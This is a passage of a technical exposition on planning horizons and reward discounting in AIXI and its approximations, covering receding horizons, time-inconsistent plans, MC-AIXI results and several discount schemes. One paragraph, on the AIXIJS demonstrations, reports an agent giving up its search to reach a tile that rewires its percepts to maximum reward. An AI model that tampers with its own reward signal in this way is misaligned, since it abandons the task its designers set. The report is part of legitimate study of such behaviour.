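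The proof compares the error the agent makes by ignoring everything after the last cycle it plans for with the smallest margin by which a best action beats an inferior one in any state. The error shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each cycle added, while the margin is greater than zero because there are finitely many states and actions. Once the error is less than half the margin, no inferior action can look best. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most 10 × 0.9^n when the agent looks n cycles beyond the present one. If the margin is 0.1, n = 51 is enough. With γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives n = 757.

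Discounting also settles the choice between A and B. With γ = 0.9, A is still better for m = 28, but B is better for every m from 29 on. With γ = 0.99, the switching continues up to m = 526. The theorem doesn't always single out one action, though. If two actions tie in the endless problem, only one of them may be optimal for each finite horizon, and which one may keep changing as the horizon grows.

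Without discounting, the theorem needs a further assumption. Piunovskiy's version requires that the value of one additional cycle approaches the same amount in every state as the horizon grows. The agent's decisions in all but the last K cycles then achieve the highest possible average reward. The requirement is met if the best average is the same from every starting state and no policy achieving it makes the process periodic. Streams A and B are periodic, and an additional cycle is worth 2 to an agent on one stream and 0 to an agent on the other.

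Piunovskiy also gives an example in which the best action never settles, even though one action has a better long-run rate than the other. A walker moves down a line of numbered positions and collects a reward for each move until it passes below 0. A steady move takes it down two positions for a reward of 2. A risky move gives a slightly larger reward, say 2.2, but has a 0.5 probability of taking it down three positions instead of two. The steady move earns 1 per position, while the risky one averages 0.88. But a walker that lands exactly on 0 can still make one more full move, so even positions are worth relatively more. However far the walker is from the end, the steady move is best from an even position above 0, and the risky move is best from an odd position because it may bring the walker to an even one.

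Other turnpike theorems make different assumptions. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) distinguishes results for infinite-horizon discounted problems from the classical ones, which cover finite horizons without discounting. The classical theorems often assume a closed, bounded and convex state space and a smooth, strictly concave utility function. Their proofs depend on this concavity, and an arbitrary computer program need not have any similar property.

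AIXI's environments don't meet the assumptions for finite processes either. Their states are complete histories, so there are infinitely many. Both of Hutter's test environments need infinitely many states. If only the first ten cycles of work in a row counted towards a holiday, finitely many states would describe the work-and-holiday environment. The agent would gain nothing by working longer, so it would have no reason to postpone the first holiday indefinitely. Over a long life, it could get an average reward of 0.91 by alternating ten cycles of work with 100 of holiday.

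The best average can also depend on the starting point. In Heaven and Hell, the first action fixes it at 1 or 0 forever. Hutter remarks that the real world isn't ergodic, meaning roughly that an agent can't always get back to where it was. His example is losing an arm. The mixture ξ also includes environments with a fixed rhythm, such as the one with streams A and B.

If geometric discounting is added to AIXI, part of the classical theorem still holds. The error from ignoring distant rewards shrinks by a factor of γ with each cycle added to the horizon, so after any given history in which one action is strictly best, the agent will choose that action if its horizon is long enough. But no single horizon K is guaranteed to work for all histories, because there are infinitely many of them and the margin between the best action and the next can be arbitrarily small.

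## Moving the horizon forward with the agent

Someone has to guess the value of a fixed lifetime m, and an agent with an endless lifetime may wait forever. A third option is the receding horizon, which keeps the number of planned cycles at a constant h, so that in cycle k the agent plans through cycle m_k = k + h - 1.

### What a constant horizon offers

With a moving horizon, the agent's planning takes the same amount of computation in every cycle. In an exact calculation with two actions and two possible percepts, each further cycle multiplies the number of histories by 4. An agent planning over a lifetime of 100 cycles would have to consider about 10^60 histories in cycle 1, while an agent with a moving horizon of h = 10 considers about a million in each cycle. Hutter notes that chess and other game programs often limit their search this way.

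The agent also never reaches a last cycle, so the end-of-life behaviour described earlier disappears. In the Last Moment problem, jumping gives a reward of 1 and then −1 in every later cycle. An agent with h = 2 expects a total of 0 if it jumps now and 1 if it stays now and jumps in the next cycle, so it stays. It faces the same choice in every cycle and never jumps. The agent with the machine services it forever if h is at least 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a player who copies its previous move, an agent with h = 2 expects 3 + 5 = 8 from cooperating now and defecting next, and 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting twice. It therefore cooperates in every round, while always planning to defect in the next one.

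A receding horizon can also prevent the endless work that an infinite lifetime causes in the work-and-holiday example. Once the agent has earned h cycles of paid holiday, more work can't increase its reward sum, so it rests. With h = 10, it works for three or four cycles, depending on how it breaks a tie, and earns a reward in about three quarters of all cycles.

### How MC-AIXI plans

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI, a program that replaces both parts of AIXI with something a computer can run. It replaces ξ with a mixture of simpler models that predict the next bit of a percept from a limited number of recent bits. It replaces the full expectimax tree with a random sample of possible futures, each h cycles long, sampled more often from the branches that look promising. The time needed to simulate one future grows only in proportion to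 h and doesn't depend on the agent's age.

They explain that AIXI itself could always plan to the end of its lifespan. Their program doesn't have enough computing time to do this, so it uses the longest fixed horizon it can compute in the time available. They expected this to work because a little planning is often enough once an agent knows how its environment behaves.

The table gives the horizon for each test task. It also compares MC-AIXI's average reward per cycle with that of a simpler planner, which had the same horizon and learned model but assumed that every action after the first would be random.

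| Task | Horizon h | MC-AIXI | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of four cells in a row | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 3.97 | -0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 9 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
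| Pacman with limited vision | 4 | not compared | not compared |

With enough experience and simulations, MC-AIXI came close to the best possible reward on the first eight tasks. This was an important result around 2010 because it showed that an agent derived from AIXI could run on an ordinary workstation, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It is weak evidence that short horizons are enough in general, because the simpler planner did about as well on most tasks. Veness and colleagues suggest that these tasks depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

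The exception is Extended Tiger, in which the agent has to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. It can hear the tiger only while sitting and open a door only while standing. So it has to listen, stand up and then open a door, which takes at least three cycles. The horizon of 4 covers this sequence, but a planner that assumes random later actions assigns no value to listening.

A short horizon also limits how much the agent explores. In the earlier example, the agent tried an unknown action only if p > 1/(n + 1). With a moving horizon, h replaces n, so the threshold never changes. If h = 4, the agent tries the action only if its chance of success exceeds 1/5, even if it will run for millions of cycles. Veness and colleagues therefore made the program sometimes take random actions during learning. Their main convergence theorem doesn't directly cover moving horizons, since it concerns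 agents that plan to the end of a fixed lifespan.

The meaning of m varies between papers. Veness and colleagues write the formula for AIXI itself with the sum r_t + … + r_{t+m}, so their m is a distance from the present, not a cycle number. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) uses the same formula. Taken literally, this formula gives AIXI a receding horizon of m + 1 cycles, whereas Hutter's later texts fix a lifetime.

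### A bonus the agent never claims

The agent does well in the Last Moment problem because it never carries out the last part of its plan. For the same reason, it does very badly when the last part is the valuable one.

In the growing-bonus example, an agent with h = 2 can claim (k-1)/k in cycle k or wait and claim k/(k+1) in the next cycle. The second amount is always larger, by 1/(k(k+1)). In cycle 2, the agent passes up 1/2 because it plans to claim 2/3 in cycle 3, but when cycle 3 comes, it passes up 2/3 because it plans to claim 3/4 in cycle 4. This repeats in every cycle, so the agent never claims the bonus and earns 0.

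Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use almost the same example, with each bonus available one cycle earlier. Their agent can move up, which ends the game with a reward, or move right, which continues it. Moving up earns 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2 and 3/4 in cycle 3. With a horizon of 2, the agent moves right in cycle 1, planning to move up in cycle 2 for 2/3. In cycle 2, it moves right again, now planning to move up in cycle 3 for 3/4, and it keeps moving right forever. Lattimore and Hutter present this as an example of the worst behaviour that inconsistent planning can cause.

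Increasing h doesn't help here. With h = 100, the agent always plans to claim 99 cycles later and still earns nothing. Only h = 1 works, because the agent then can't see the larger bonus. In cycle 1, both actions are worth 0. If the agent breaks this tie by waiting, it claims 1/2 in cycle 2.

The loss can also be partial. In the work-and-holiday example with h = 12, the agent's only best plan in cycle 1 is to work for three cycles and rest for nine. In cycle 2, its horizon extends to cycle 13, so it can also earn 9 by resting at once, then working for three cycles and resting for eight. If it breaks this tie in favour of rest, it takes one paid holiday cycle and returns to its starting state. It then alternates between work and rest, earning a reward in half of its cycles instead of the planned three quarters.

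### The agent's mistake about itself

The agents in these examples know their environment, so their mistake isn't about μ. In cycle k, the formula evaluates all later actions by a sum that ends at m_k. The agent therefore assumes that in cycle k+1 it will choose the action that is best for

r_{k+1} + … + r_{m_k}

When cycle k+1 comes, it chooses the action that is best for

r_{k+1} + … + r_{m_k} + r_{m_k + 1}

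The added reward can change the choice. In the growing-bonus example with h = 2, the agent assumes in cycle 5 that it will count only r_6 in cycle 6, so it expects to claim 5/6 then. In cycle 6, it counts both r_6 and r_7, so it waits for 6/7 instead. In cycle k, the agent plans as if it will still stop counting rewards at m_k in later cycles, but in those cycles it also counts rewards after m_k.

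AIXI can't correct this mistake by learning. The mixture ξ predicts percepts for given actions, but it doesn't predict the actions, which the formula determines by taking maxima. Even after a thousand cycles in which AIXI planned to claim in the next cycle and then didn't, it still calculates as if it will claim in the next one.

With a fixed lifetime, m_{k+1} equals m_k, so the assumption is true and the agent keeps to its plan.

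### Looking further ahead

One remedy is to increase h, which works in many environments. Suppose an agent can stay put for a reward of 0.1 per cycle, or walk for nine cycles without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 per cycle. With h = 10, both plans are worth 1. With h = 11, walking is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.1, so the agent walks.

But Hutter points out that for every h there is a task that needs a longer horizon. If the walk takes h cycles, the agent counts only the reward it would lose by leaving, so it stays forever, however large the reward at the distant place.

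*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a set of browser demonstrations of AIXI and related agents, shows how abruptly a distant reward can start to affect an agent's behavior. In one maze, an agent searches for a tile that dispenses rewards. The maze also contains a tile that alters the agent so that all its later percepts carry the maximum reward. The agent searches normally until this second tile comes within its horizon of six cycles, then gives up the search and heads straight for that tile.

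A long horizon is safer if later rewards also count less. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on how much an agent whose weights change over time can lose, judged by its weights in cycle 1. The bound is essentially the sum of those changes. Suppose the reward of cycle k has weight 0.9^k, but the agent ignores rewards h or more cycles ahead. With h = 50, it can lose at most about 0.09, while its starting weights add up to about 9. With h = 10, the bound is 4.1 and the starting weights add up to 5.9, so the bound is too loose to be very useful.

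If all rewards within the horizon count equally, the bound is uninformative. Each new cycle brings in one reward at full weight, and the changes add up to 2h, which exceeds the agent's maximum possible loss of h. This is consistent with the growing-bonus example, where no increase in h helps. With weights of 0.9^k, even h = 2 is enough for the agent to claim the bonus. In cycle 4, it can claim 0.75 immediately or wait one cycle for 0.8, which is worth only 0.72 after discounting, so it claims the bonus in cycle 4, as it would without the cut-off.

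### Estimating what comes after the horizon

Chess programs don't treat everything beyond their search depth as worthless. They add a heuristic value, such as a count of the pieces on the board, at the last planned cycle. The agent then maximises

r_k + … + r_{m_k} + estimated value of the history up to m_k

A good estimate can make up for a short horizon. In the walking example, the designer could give each position a value that rises as the agent gets closer to the high-reward place, and the agent would then set out even with h = 1. If the estimates are exactly right and the best total is finite and attainable, planning one cycle ahead is always enough. Such estimates are hard to find. People who write chess programs can base theirs on what they know about chess, but AIXI has to cope with every computable environment, and no one has a comparable rule of thumb for all of them. Pardo and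 colleagues' robots learned their estimates from experience, but each robot had to learn only one task.

An estimate doesn't stop the agent from postponing a reward, either. In the growing-bonus example, claiming the bonus in the next cycle is still worth more than claiming it now, whatever value the designer gives to histories with no claim yet, and a high value only makes waiting more attractive. To prevent this, the designer would have to make late claims worth less, which amounts to discounting.

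Lattimore and Hutter observe that game programs with a fixed search depth seldom seem to be seriously inconsistent. They explain that most strategic games don't have rewards like those in their example. This is plausible, since a chess program can't usually improve a win by delaying it. But if a win counts the same whenever it comes, winning now has the same value as winning two moves later. A program that breaks such ties badly could put off a forced win indefinitely, so its designer has to give faster wins a slightly higher value.

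### Predicting the later selves

The agent could instead keep its horizon and correct its assumption about how it will act later. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent in each cycle as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action, judging the outcome by its own weights and taking into account what the later players will do.

In one of their examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 in cycle 1 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 in cycle 1 and choose again in cycle 2. The second choice is between 3 in cycle 2, and 1 in cycle 2 followed by 3 in cycle 3. In cycle 1, the agent weights the rewards of cycles 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. In cycle 2, it weights the rewards of cycles 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

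| Rewards in cycles 1, 2, 3 | Value in cycle 1 | Value in cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | not available |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that assumes it will follow its plan passes up the 4 because it expects to get the third row, worth 9. In cycle 2 it prefers the second row instead, and ends with 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this switch takes the 4, which is worth 8 by those same weights.

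For the agent that can move up or right with h = 2, Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two solutions in which no player would gain by changing its action. In the first, the agent moves up in every odd cycle if it is still in the game, and in the second it does so in every even cycle. A player waits for the larger reward if its successor will move up. Otherwise it moves up at once, because waiting would bring no reward within its horizon. The first solution earns 1/2 and the second 2/3, while the original agent earns 0.

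The same reasoning gives ten solutions for the growing bonus with h = 10. The players willing to claim must be exactly ten cycles apart, so the first of them can be in any cycle from 1 to 10, and the agent earns between 0 and 0.9. If the first player can pick the solution, it picks the one with the claim in cycle 10, which is also when an agent with a fixed lifetime of 10 would claim.

This approach requires the agent to know in every cycle exactly how it will weight rewards in all later cycles. The players also have to settle on one of the solutions, although different solutions can give different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use weights that don't cause the conflict.

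The calculation is also harder. To predict its action in the next cycle, the agent has to know what it will do in later cycles, including those beyond its present horizon, and this chain has no last cycle to work backwards from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a solution exists by solving versions of the problem that end later and later, and then taking a limit. But this approach loses the main advantage of a receding horizon, which was the small, constant amount of computation needed for planning.

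### What inconsistency costs trained agents

The examples so far were built to show inconsistency at its worst. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) measured its effect on programs that learned to play 50 Atari video games in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. They tested a sliding discount, in which a reward's weight depends only on its distance from the present. A receding horizon is one kind of sliding discount, with weight 1 for the next h cycles and 0 after that, but they didn't test it or AIXI.

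Moghimi and colleagues gave a reward t steps away the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + 0.05t). Economists often use hyperbolic weights to describe people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. At the start of a game, a reward at step 40 counts two thirds as much as one at step 20. If the agent measures t from step 20 once it gets there, the later reward counts only half as much as the immediate one.

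The baseline, a method Fedus and colleagues published in 2019, starts afresh in this way at every step. Moghimi and colleagues' consistent agent keeps the proportions it had at the start, so the later reward still counts two thirds as much. Both agents learn values for the same ten geometric discount factors and combine them into an approximately hyperbolic total. The baseline uses a fixed mixture, while the consistent agent adjusts its mixture as the game goes on.

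The consistent agent did better in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18%. But it also received the current time step as an input, which the baseline didn't, and Pardo and colleagues had found that this input can help by itself. Moghimi and colleagues therefore trained a second inconsistent baseline that did receive the time step. The consistent agent did better than this baseline in 33 games, with a mean improvement of 15.7% and a median of 8.0%. If each agent were equally likely to do better in each game, a result of 33 or more would happen less than 2% of the time.

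The size of the improvement is less certain. Moghimi and colleagues trained each agent only three times per game, for a fifth of the usual number of frames, and left out some especially hard games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also computed the scores from clipped rewards, which limit how much any single reward can count.

Another possible explanation for the wins is that the consistent agent becomes more farsighted than the baseline, because it gives more weight to its larger discount factors as a game goes on. An agent that always used the largest of the ten discount factors did worse than the consistent agent in 36 games, which is evidence against this explanation. But that agent didn't receive the time step, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of consistency from the benefit of looking further ahead.

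## Discounting future rewards

An agent with a constant horizon changes its plans because each new cycle brings in a reward that it had ignored until then. To prevent this, a designer can give every cycle a weight in advance and never alter it. Let γ_i be the weight of the reward in cycle i, and let Γ_k be the sum of all weights from cycle k onwards, which has to be finite. In cycle k, the agent maximises the expected value of

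V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} + γ_{k+2} r_{k+2} + …) / Γ_k

In his 2006 paper, Hutter calls V_k the discounted value. The sum has no last term, so nobody has to choose a last cycle.

### Why the value exists and the plans hold

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the sum in brackets lies between 0 and Γ_k, so V_k lies between 0 and 1. This holds even if the rewards alternate or come in ever longer runs, which isn't guaranteed for total or average reward. Dividing by Γ_k makes values at different ages comparable, since a value of 1 always means the highest possible reward in every remaining cycle. It doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the divisor is the same for every plan.

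A best policy also exists in every environment if the weights have a finite sum, rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many actions and percepts, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. Two plans that agree on every cycle before m can differ in value by at most Γ_m/Γ_k, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. In the growing-bonus example, waiting a million cycles before claiming therefore has almost the same value as waiting forever, whereas without discounting the first earns a total of almost 1 and the second earns 0.

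As under an uncertain lifetime, the plans are consistent because each weight depends on the cycle itself and not on its distance from the present, so the ratio between the weights of two cycles never changes.

Lattimore and Hutter allow the agent to use a different list of weights in each cycle. They prove that it keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when the list it uses in cycle k is, from cycle k onwards, a multiple of its first list. Such an agent keeps to its plans because multiplying all weights by the same number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Conversely, if the ratio between the weights of cycles 5 and 8 changes while the agent is waiting for cycle 5, its preference reverses for some pair of rewards, one in each of these cycles.

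Geometric weights are the only ones that depend purely on how far ahead a reward is and still keep the agent's plans consistent over time. Suppose a reward in the next cycle always counts 0.8 times as much as an immediate one. In cycle 2, the agent will then count cycle 3 0.8 times as much as cycle 2. To be consistent, it must use the same ratio in cycle 1, when cycle 2 itself counts 0.8, so cycle 3 must count 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The same argument fixes every later weight. Lattimore and Hutter credit the original result to Strotz, who proved it in the 1950s.

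### How far ahead the weights reach

Every future cycle has some weight, but most of the weight lies within some distance of the present. Hutter defines the effective horizon in cycle k as the smallest h for which Γ_{k+h} is at most half of Γ_k. He also uses a simpler quantity, the quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k, which is the number of cycles the remaining weight would cover if each had the same weight as the present one.

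His table compares five kinds of discount. The sign ≈ marks values that become accurate only for large k.

| Discount | γ_k | Γ_k | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | m - k + 1 | (m - k + 1)/2 | m - k + 1 |
| Geometric | γ^k | γ^k/(1-γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 1/(1-γ) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | k + 1 |
| Power | k^(-1-ε), with ε > 0 | ≈ k^(-ε)/ε | ≈ (2^(1/ε) - 1)·k | ≈ k/ε |
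| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | ≈ 1/ln k | ≈ k² | ≈ k ln k |

The effective horizon shrinks with age under a finite lifetime, stays constant under geometric weights, and grows under the other three. (In the introduction to the same paper, Hutter gives the geometric horizon as roughly ln(1/γ). That number falls as γ rises, so the table's formula is the one to use.)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a case between geometric and power discounts, with weights e^(-√k)/√k. Half of the remaining weight at cycle k falls within the next 1.4·√k cycles or so, which gives an effective horizon of about 139 cycles when the agent is 10,000 cycles old. The paper's printed formula gives about half that because it omits a factor of 2.

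A designer who approximates AIXI may want the horizon to cover more than half of the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* therefore replaces the half with any fraction ε, and shows that ignoring rewards beyond the resulting horizon changes a policy's value by at most ε. For an error of at most 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.99 has to plan 459 cycles ahead at every age. An agent with quadratic weights has to plan 99k cycles ahead in cycle k, which is 990 in cycle 10 and 99,000 in cycle 1,000. Planning with a horizon that grows with age therefore takes more and more computation.

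### Geometric weights

With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is ln 2 / ln(1/0.95) = 13.5, or 14 whole cycles. It is 69 cycles for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. *Universal Intelligence* gives about 20 cycles for γ = 0.95 because it uses 1/(1-γ) as the horizon, which covers nearly two thirds of the weight instead of half.

In the growing-bonus example, an agent that discounts by a factor of γ per cycle claims the bonus in the first cycle k for which k² ≥ 1/(1-γ). From that cycle on, the bonus now, (k-1)/k, is worth at least as much as the discounted bonus one cycle later, γ·k/(k+1). The rule is the same as for an agent with a constant chance of survival, although this agent is certain to survive and values later rewards less.

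In the work-and-holiday example, the agent is back in its starting position when a paid holiday runs out. Geometric weights look the same from there as they did in cycle 1, so it repeats the same plan forever. Working s cycles and resting s² cycles, over and over, has the value

(γ^s - γ^(s+s²)) / (1 - γ^(s+s²))

The table shows the best s for four values of γ, along with the cycle in which the agent claims the growing bonus.

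| γ | Effective horizon | Claims bonus in cycle | Bonus | Works, then rests | Share of cycles paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 4 | 0.75 | 3, then 9 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 5 | 0.80 | 5, then 25 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 0.90 | 11, then 121 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 32 | 0.97 | 35, then 1,225 | 97% |

All four agents do something reasonable with the bonus, unlike an agent with an endless lifetime or a constant horizon of 2. But AIXI's definition gives no reason to prefer one row over another, which supports Hutter's objection that "every damping introduces a time scale". He held this view from the beginning, and in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* he had already called exponential discounting "no real solution" for the same reason.

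Even a γ very close to 1 sets a time scale. As γ approaches 1, the agent claims the bonus later and later, and in the limit it never does. The designer therefore has to fix some γ below 1 in advance, and Hutter asks how to choose it. Starting with a low γ and raising it as the agent matures doesn't work either. An agent with γ = 0.9 plans to claim in cycle 4, but if γ has risen to 0.999 by then, it waits until cycle 32. If the designer keeps γ above 1 - 1/k² in every cycle k, the agent never claims.

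Any fixed γ will also be too low for some tasks. An agent with γ = 0.87 has an effective horizon of 5, which Hutter considers enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. If winning is the only source of reward, this agent still prefers a win 40 moves away to no win, unlike an agent with a cut-off at five cycles. But it would choose a position that wins immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses over one that certainly wins six cycles later, because it values the later win at only 0.87^6 ≈ 0.43 of an immediate one. In a game as long as chess, a player with this preference would often lose from a winning position.

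Geometric weights also have a practical drawback in experiments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a way to test agents on many randomly generated environments. Discounting would let each trial end once the remaining weight became negligible, but it would give the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most. The tests therefore use trials of fixed length with equal weights. This brings back a lifetime m, but here the experimenter knows its value.

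Theorems still usually use geometric weights, partly because their effective horizon is bounded. *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its results to other consistent discounts only if those discounts shrink faster than some geometric sequence, which also keeps the horizon bounded.

### A horizon that grows with age

Quadratic discounting gives the reward in cycle i a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), which equals 1/i - 1/(i+1). When we add the weights from cycle k onwards, all but the first term cancel, leaving Γ_k = 1/k. Half of this total is left at cycle 2k, so the effective horizon is k. The agent therefore looks 10 cycles ahead in cycle 10 and 1,000 cycles ahead in cycle 1,000.

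Suppose the environment offers a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 ten cycles later. An agent with quadratic weights takes the 1 if the offer comes in cycle 23 or earlier, and waits for the 2 if it comes in cycle 24 or later. An agent with geometric weights would make the same choice at every age, waiting if γ is above 0.933 and taking the 1 if it is below. The quadratic agent becomes more patient with age without changing its plan. In cycle 1, it already planned to take the 1 in cycle 23 and to wait in cycle 24.

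Hutter is attracted to power discounts because of this growth. The designer doesn't need to decide whether the agent should plan a hundred cycles ahead or a million, because the agent's age sets the scale. The length of a cycle also makes little difference. If a designer divides each cycle into ten shorter ones, an agent with geometric weights needs a new γ to behave as before, while an agent with power weights still looks ahead by about its own age. In 2006, Hutter recommended quadratic weights. *Universal Intelligence* also calls them a more promising candidate than geometric ones, but it bounds the total reward instead.

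Hutter adds that people behave similarly, since someone aged k years seldom plans more than about the next k years. This is plausible as a rough description of young people, but it fits old people less well, because few 80-year-olds plan for the next 80 years. It also doesn't show that an artificial agent should plan this way.

The main drawback is that the agent is very short-sighted early on. In the growing-bonus example, the quadratic agent claims in cycle 2 and gets 1/2, because the weight halves from 1/6 in cycle 2 to 1/12 in cycle 3 and no later bonus is twice as large. Changing the exponent doesn't help, because the agent claims in cycle 2 under every power discount with a finite sum. If the bonus is the only reward the agent can ever earn, it loses almost half of what was available and can't recover it by becoming more patient later.

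The agent's behaviour also depends on which cycle the designer counts as the first. Suppose the agent trains for 100 cycles and then must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten cycles. If the count starts with training, the agent is in cycle 101 and waits. If the operator resets the count to 1 after training, the same agent with the same knowledge takes the smaller reward. Geometric weights don't have this problem, since moving the starting point multiplies all of them by the same factor.

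A power discount still requires a choice of exponent, which determines the effective horizon. According to the table, the horizon is 0.41k for ε = 2, 3k for ε = 0.5, and 1,023k for ε = 0.1. Hutter acknowledged this choice in the text printed in 2007, where he wrote the horizon as β·k. He required β to be of moderate size because a very large or very small β would be another arbitrary number to justify. He thought such a horizon might serve all practical needs, but he was uncomfortable on theoretical grounds with limiting the agent's foresight from the outset.

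In the same passage, Hutter suggests that an actual cut-off at h_k = β·k would lead to qualitatively the same behaviour as power weights, but it doesn't in the growing-bonus example. With h_k = k, the agent in cycle 2 also plans over cycle 3, where the bonus is larger, so it waits. The same happens in every later cycle, so it never claims. Like the receding horizon, this cut-off keeps adding new rewards at full weight, whereas the power weights stay fixed.

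Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discounts on a simulated agent that knew its environment. In each cycle the agent could take a reward of 4 or start on a path that gave nothing for several cycles and then 1,000. Over 200 cycles, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always following the path earned 33,000. Agents with geometric weights took the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and followed the path for γ of 0.6 or more. At 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two, probably because they were nearly equal in value and the program estimated their values by random sampling.

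With weights of k^(-1.01), the agent took the small reward for about 100 cycles, then began to alternate, and finally always followed the path, earning 15,412 in total. Lamont and colleagues compared each action with the plan the agent had made one cycle earlier, and found no changes of plan under geometric or power weights. Under one setting of hyperbolic weights, which depend only on how far ahead a reward is, the agent took the small reward in every cycle while always planning to start along the path in the next.

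Lamont and colleagues attribute the power agent's early impatience to its short effective horizon, but the published settings don't support this. In cycle 1, a reward of 1,000 in cycle 6 is worth about 164 after discounting, while taking 4 in each of the first seven cycles is worth about 10. An exact planner would have followed the path to the larger reward from the start, so the early impatience must have another cause, perhaps the sampling or a difference between the program and the published formula. The experiment is better evidence that the agent kept to its plans than that its horizon grew as the theory predicts.

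### The universal discount

In the text printed in 2007, Hutter favours a different sequence, the universal discount γ_k = 2^(-K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k. Its sum is at most 1, because no program in this scheme is the beginning of another, and the weights 2^(-ℓ) of such programs, where ℓ is a program's length in bits, never add up to more than 1. A cycle's weight depends on how simple its number is, so some extremely distant cycles still have considerable weight.

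No computable function bounds the resulting effective horizon from above. Suppose that some computable function f(k) always returned a cycle by which at least half of the weight remaining in cycle k was gone. If f is applied n times, starting from cycle 1, the remaining weight is at most 2^(-n). But the cycle reached can be described as "apply f to 1, n times". Specifying n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits, and specifying f adds a constant, so the weight of that cycle alone is at least c/(n · log² n) for some positive constant c. For large n this is far more than 2^(-n), which is a contradiction.

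The argument works however fast f grows. If f(k) = 2^k, the first few cycles reached are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next is a number with 19,729 digits. The weights still fall too slowly. Hutter describes the resulting agent as truly farsighted.

He favours this discount because a designer can use it to imitate any more impatient one. To get quadratic weights, for example, the designer multiplies the reward in each cycle k by c·γ_k/2^(-K(k)), where γ_k is the quadratic weight and c is a constant small enough that this factor never exceeds 1. The agent then multiplies the result by 2^(-K(k)), which leaves c·γ_k times the original reward. A suitable c exists for every computable sequence of weights with a finite sum. The reverse is impossible with bounded rewards. To make an agent with γ = 0.99 value the future like a quadratic one, the designer would have to give rewards that grow almost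 exponentially.

Taken literally, though, this method requires the designer to know K(k), which no program can compute. As *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* explains, a program can only approach K(k) from above. It can keep finding shorter programs that print k, but in general it can't confirm that it has found the shortest. Much of the theory therefore excludes this discount. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* assumes computable weights throughout, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) notes that many of its theorems don't apply to the proposed discount 2^(-K(k)). AIXI is itself incomputable, so the discount can still be used in a definition, but its incomputability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build an approximation.

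The weights also depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine alters K(k) by at most a constant number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight. If K(k) can differ by 10 bits between two machines, a cycle's weight can change by a factor of up to 1,024. One cycle's weight may rise while another's falls, so the ratio between them can change by a factor of about a million.

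An operator would probably notice first that the weights are uneven. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out that regular strings have short programs, while irregular ones are their own shortest description. The same is true of cycle numbers. Cycle 1,048,576 has a short program because it is 2^20, whereas a patternless number a few hundred cycles earlier might need ten bits more. The agent would then prefer a reward of 0.01 in cycle 1,048,576 to a reward of 1 in the earlier cycle. A designer could give each cycle the lowest weight reached so far, which would stop the weights from rising and keep their sum finite, but the sequence would still be incomputable.

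The text containing this proposal is dated January 2003, so Hutter's 2006 recommendation of quadratic weights came later, even though it was printed first. Unlike the universal weights, quadratic ones are computable and decrease smoothly. Hutter's own reasons are that power discounts need no artificial time scale, make the agent increasingly farsighted, and mark the boundary between the cases in the 2006 paper's theorems.

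### When discounted and average reward agree

Those theorems relate the limit of the average reward, (r_1 + … + r_m)/m, as m grows to the limit of the discounted value V_k as the agent gets older. Hutter proves that if both limits exist, they are equal for every bounded sequence of rewards and every discount whose weights never rise.

Either limit can exist without the other. Whether one implies the other depends on how fast the horizon, measured by the quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k, grows relative to the agent's age k. If it grows at least in proportion to k, a limit of the average implies a limit of V_k. If it grows at most in proportion to k, a limit of V_k implies a limit of the average. Quadratic and other power discounts meet both conditions, so under them one limit exists exactly when the other does.

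Hutter's example sequences show how each implication can fail. The geometric column uses γ = 0.9.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
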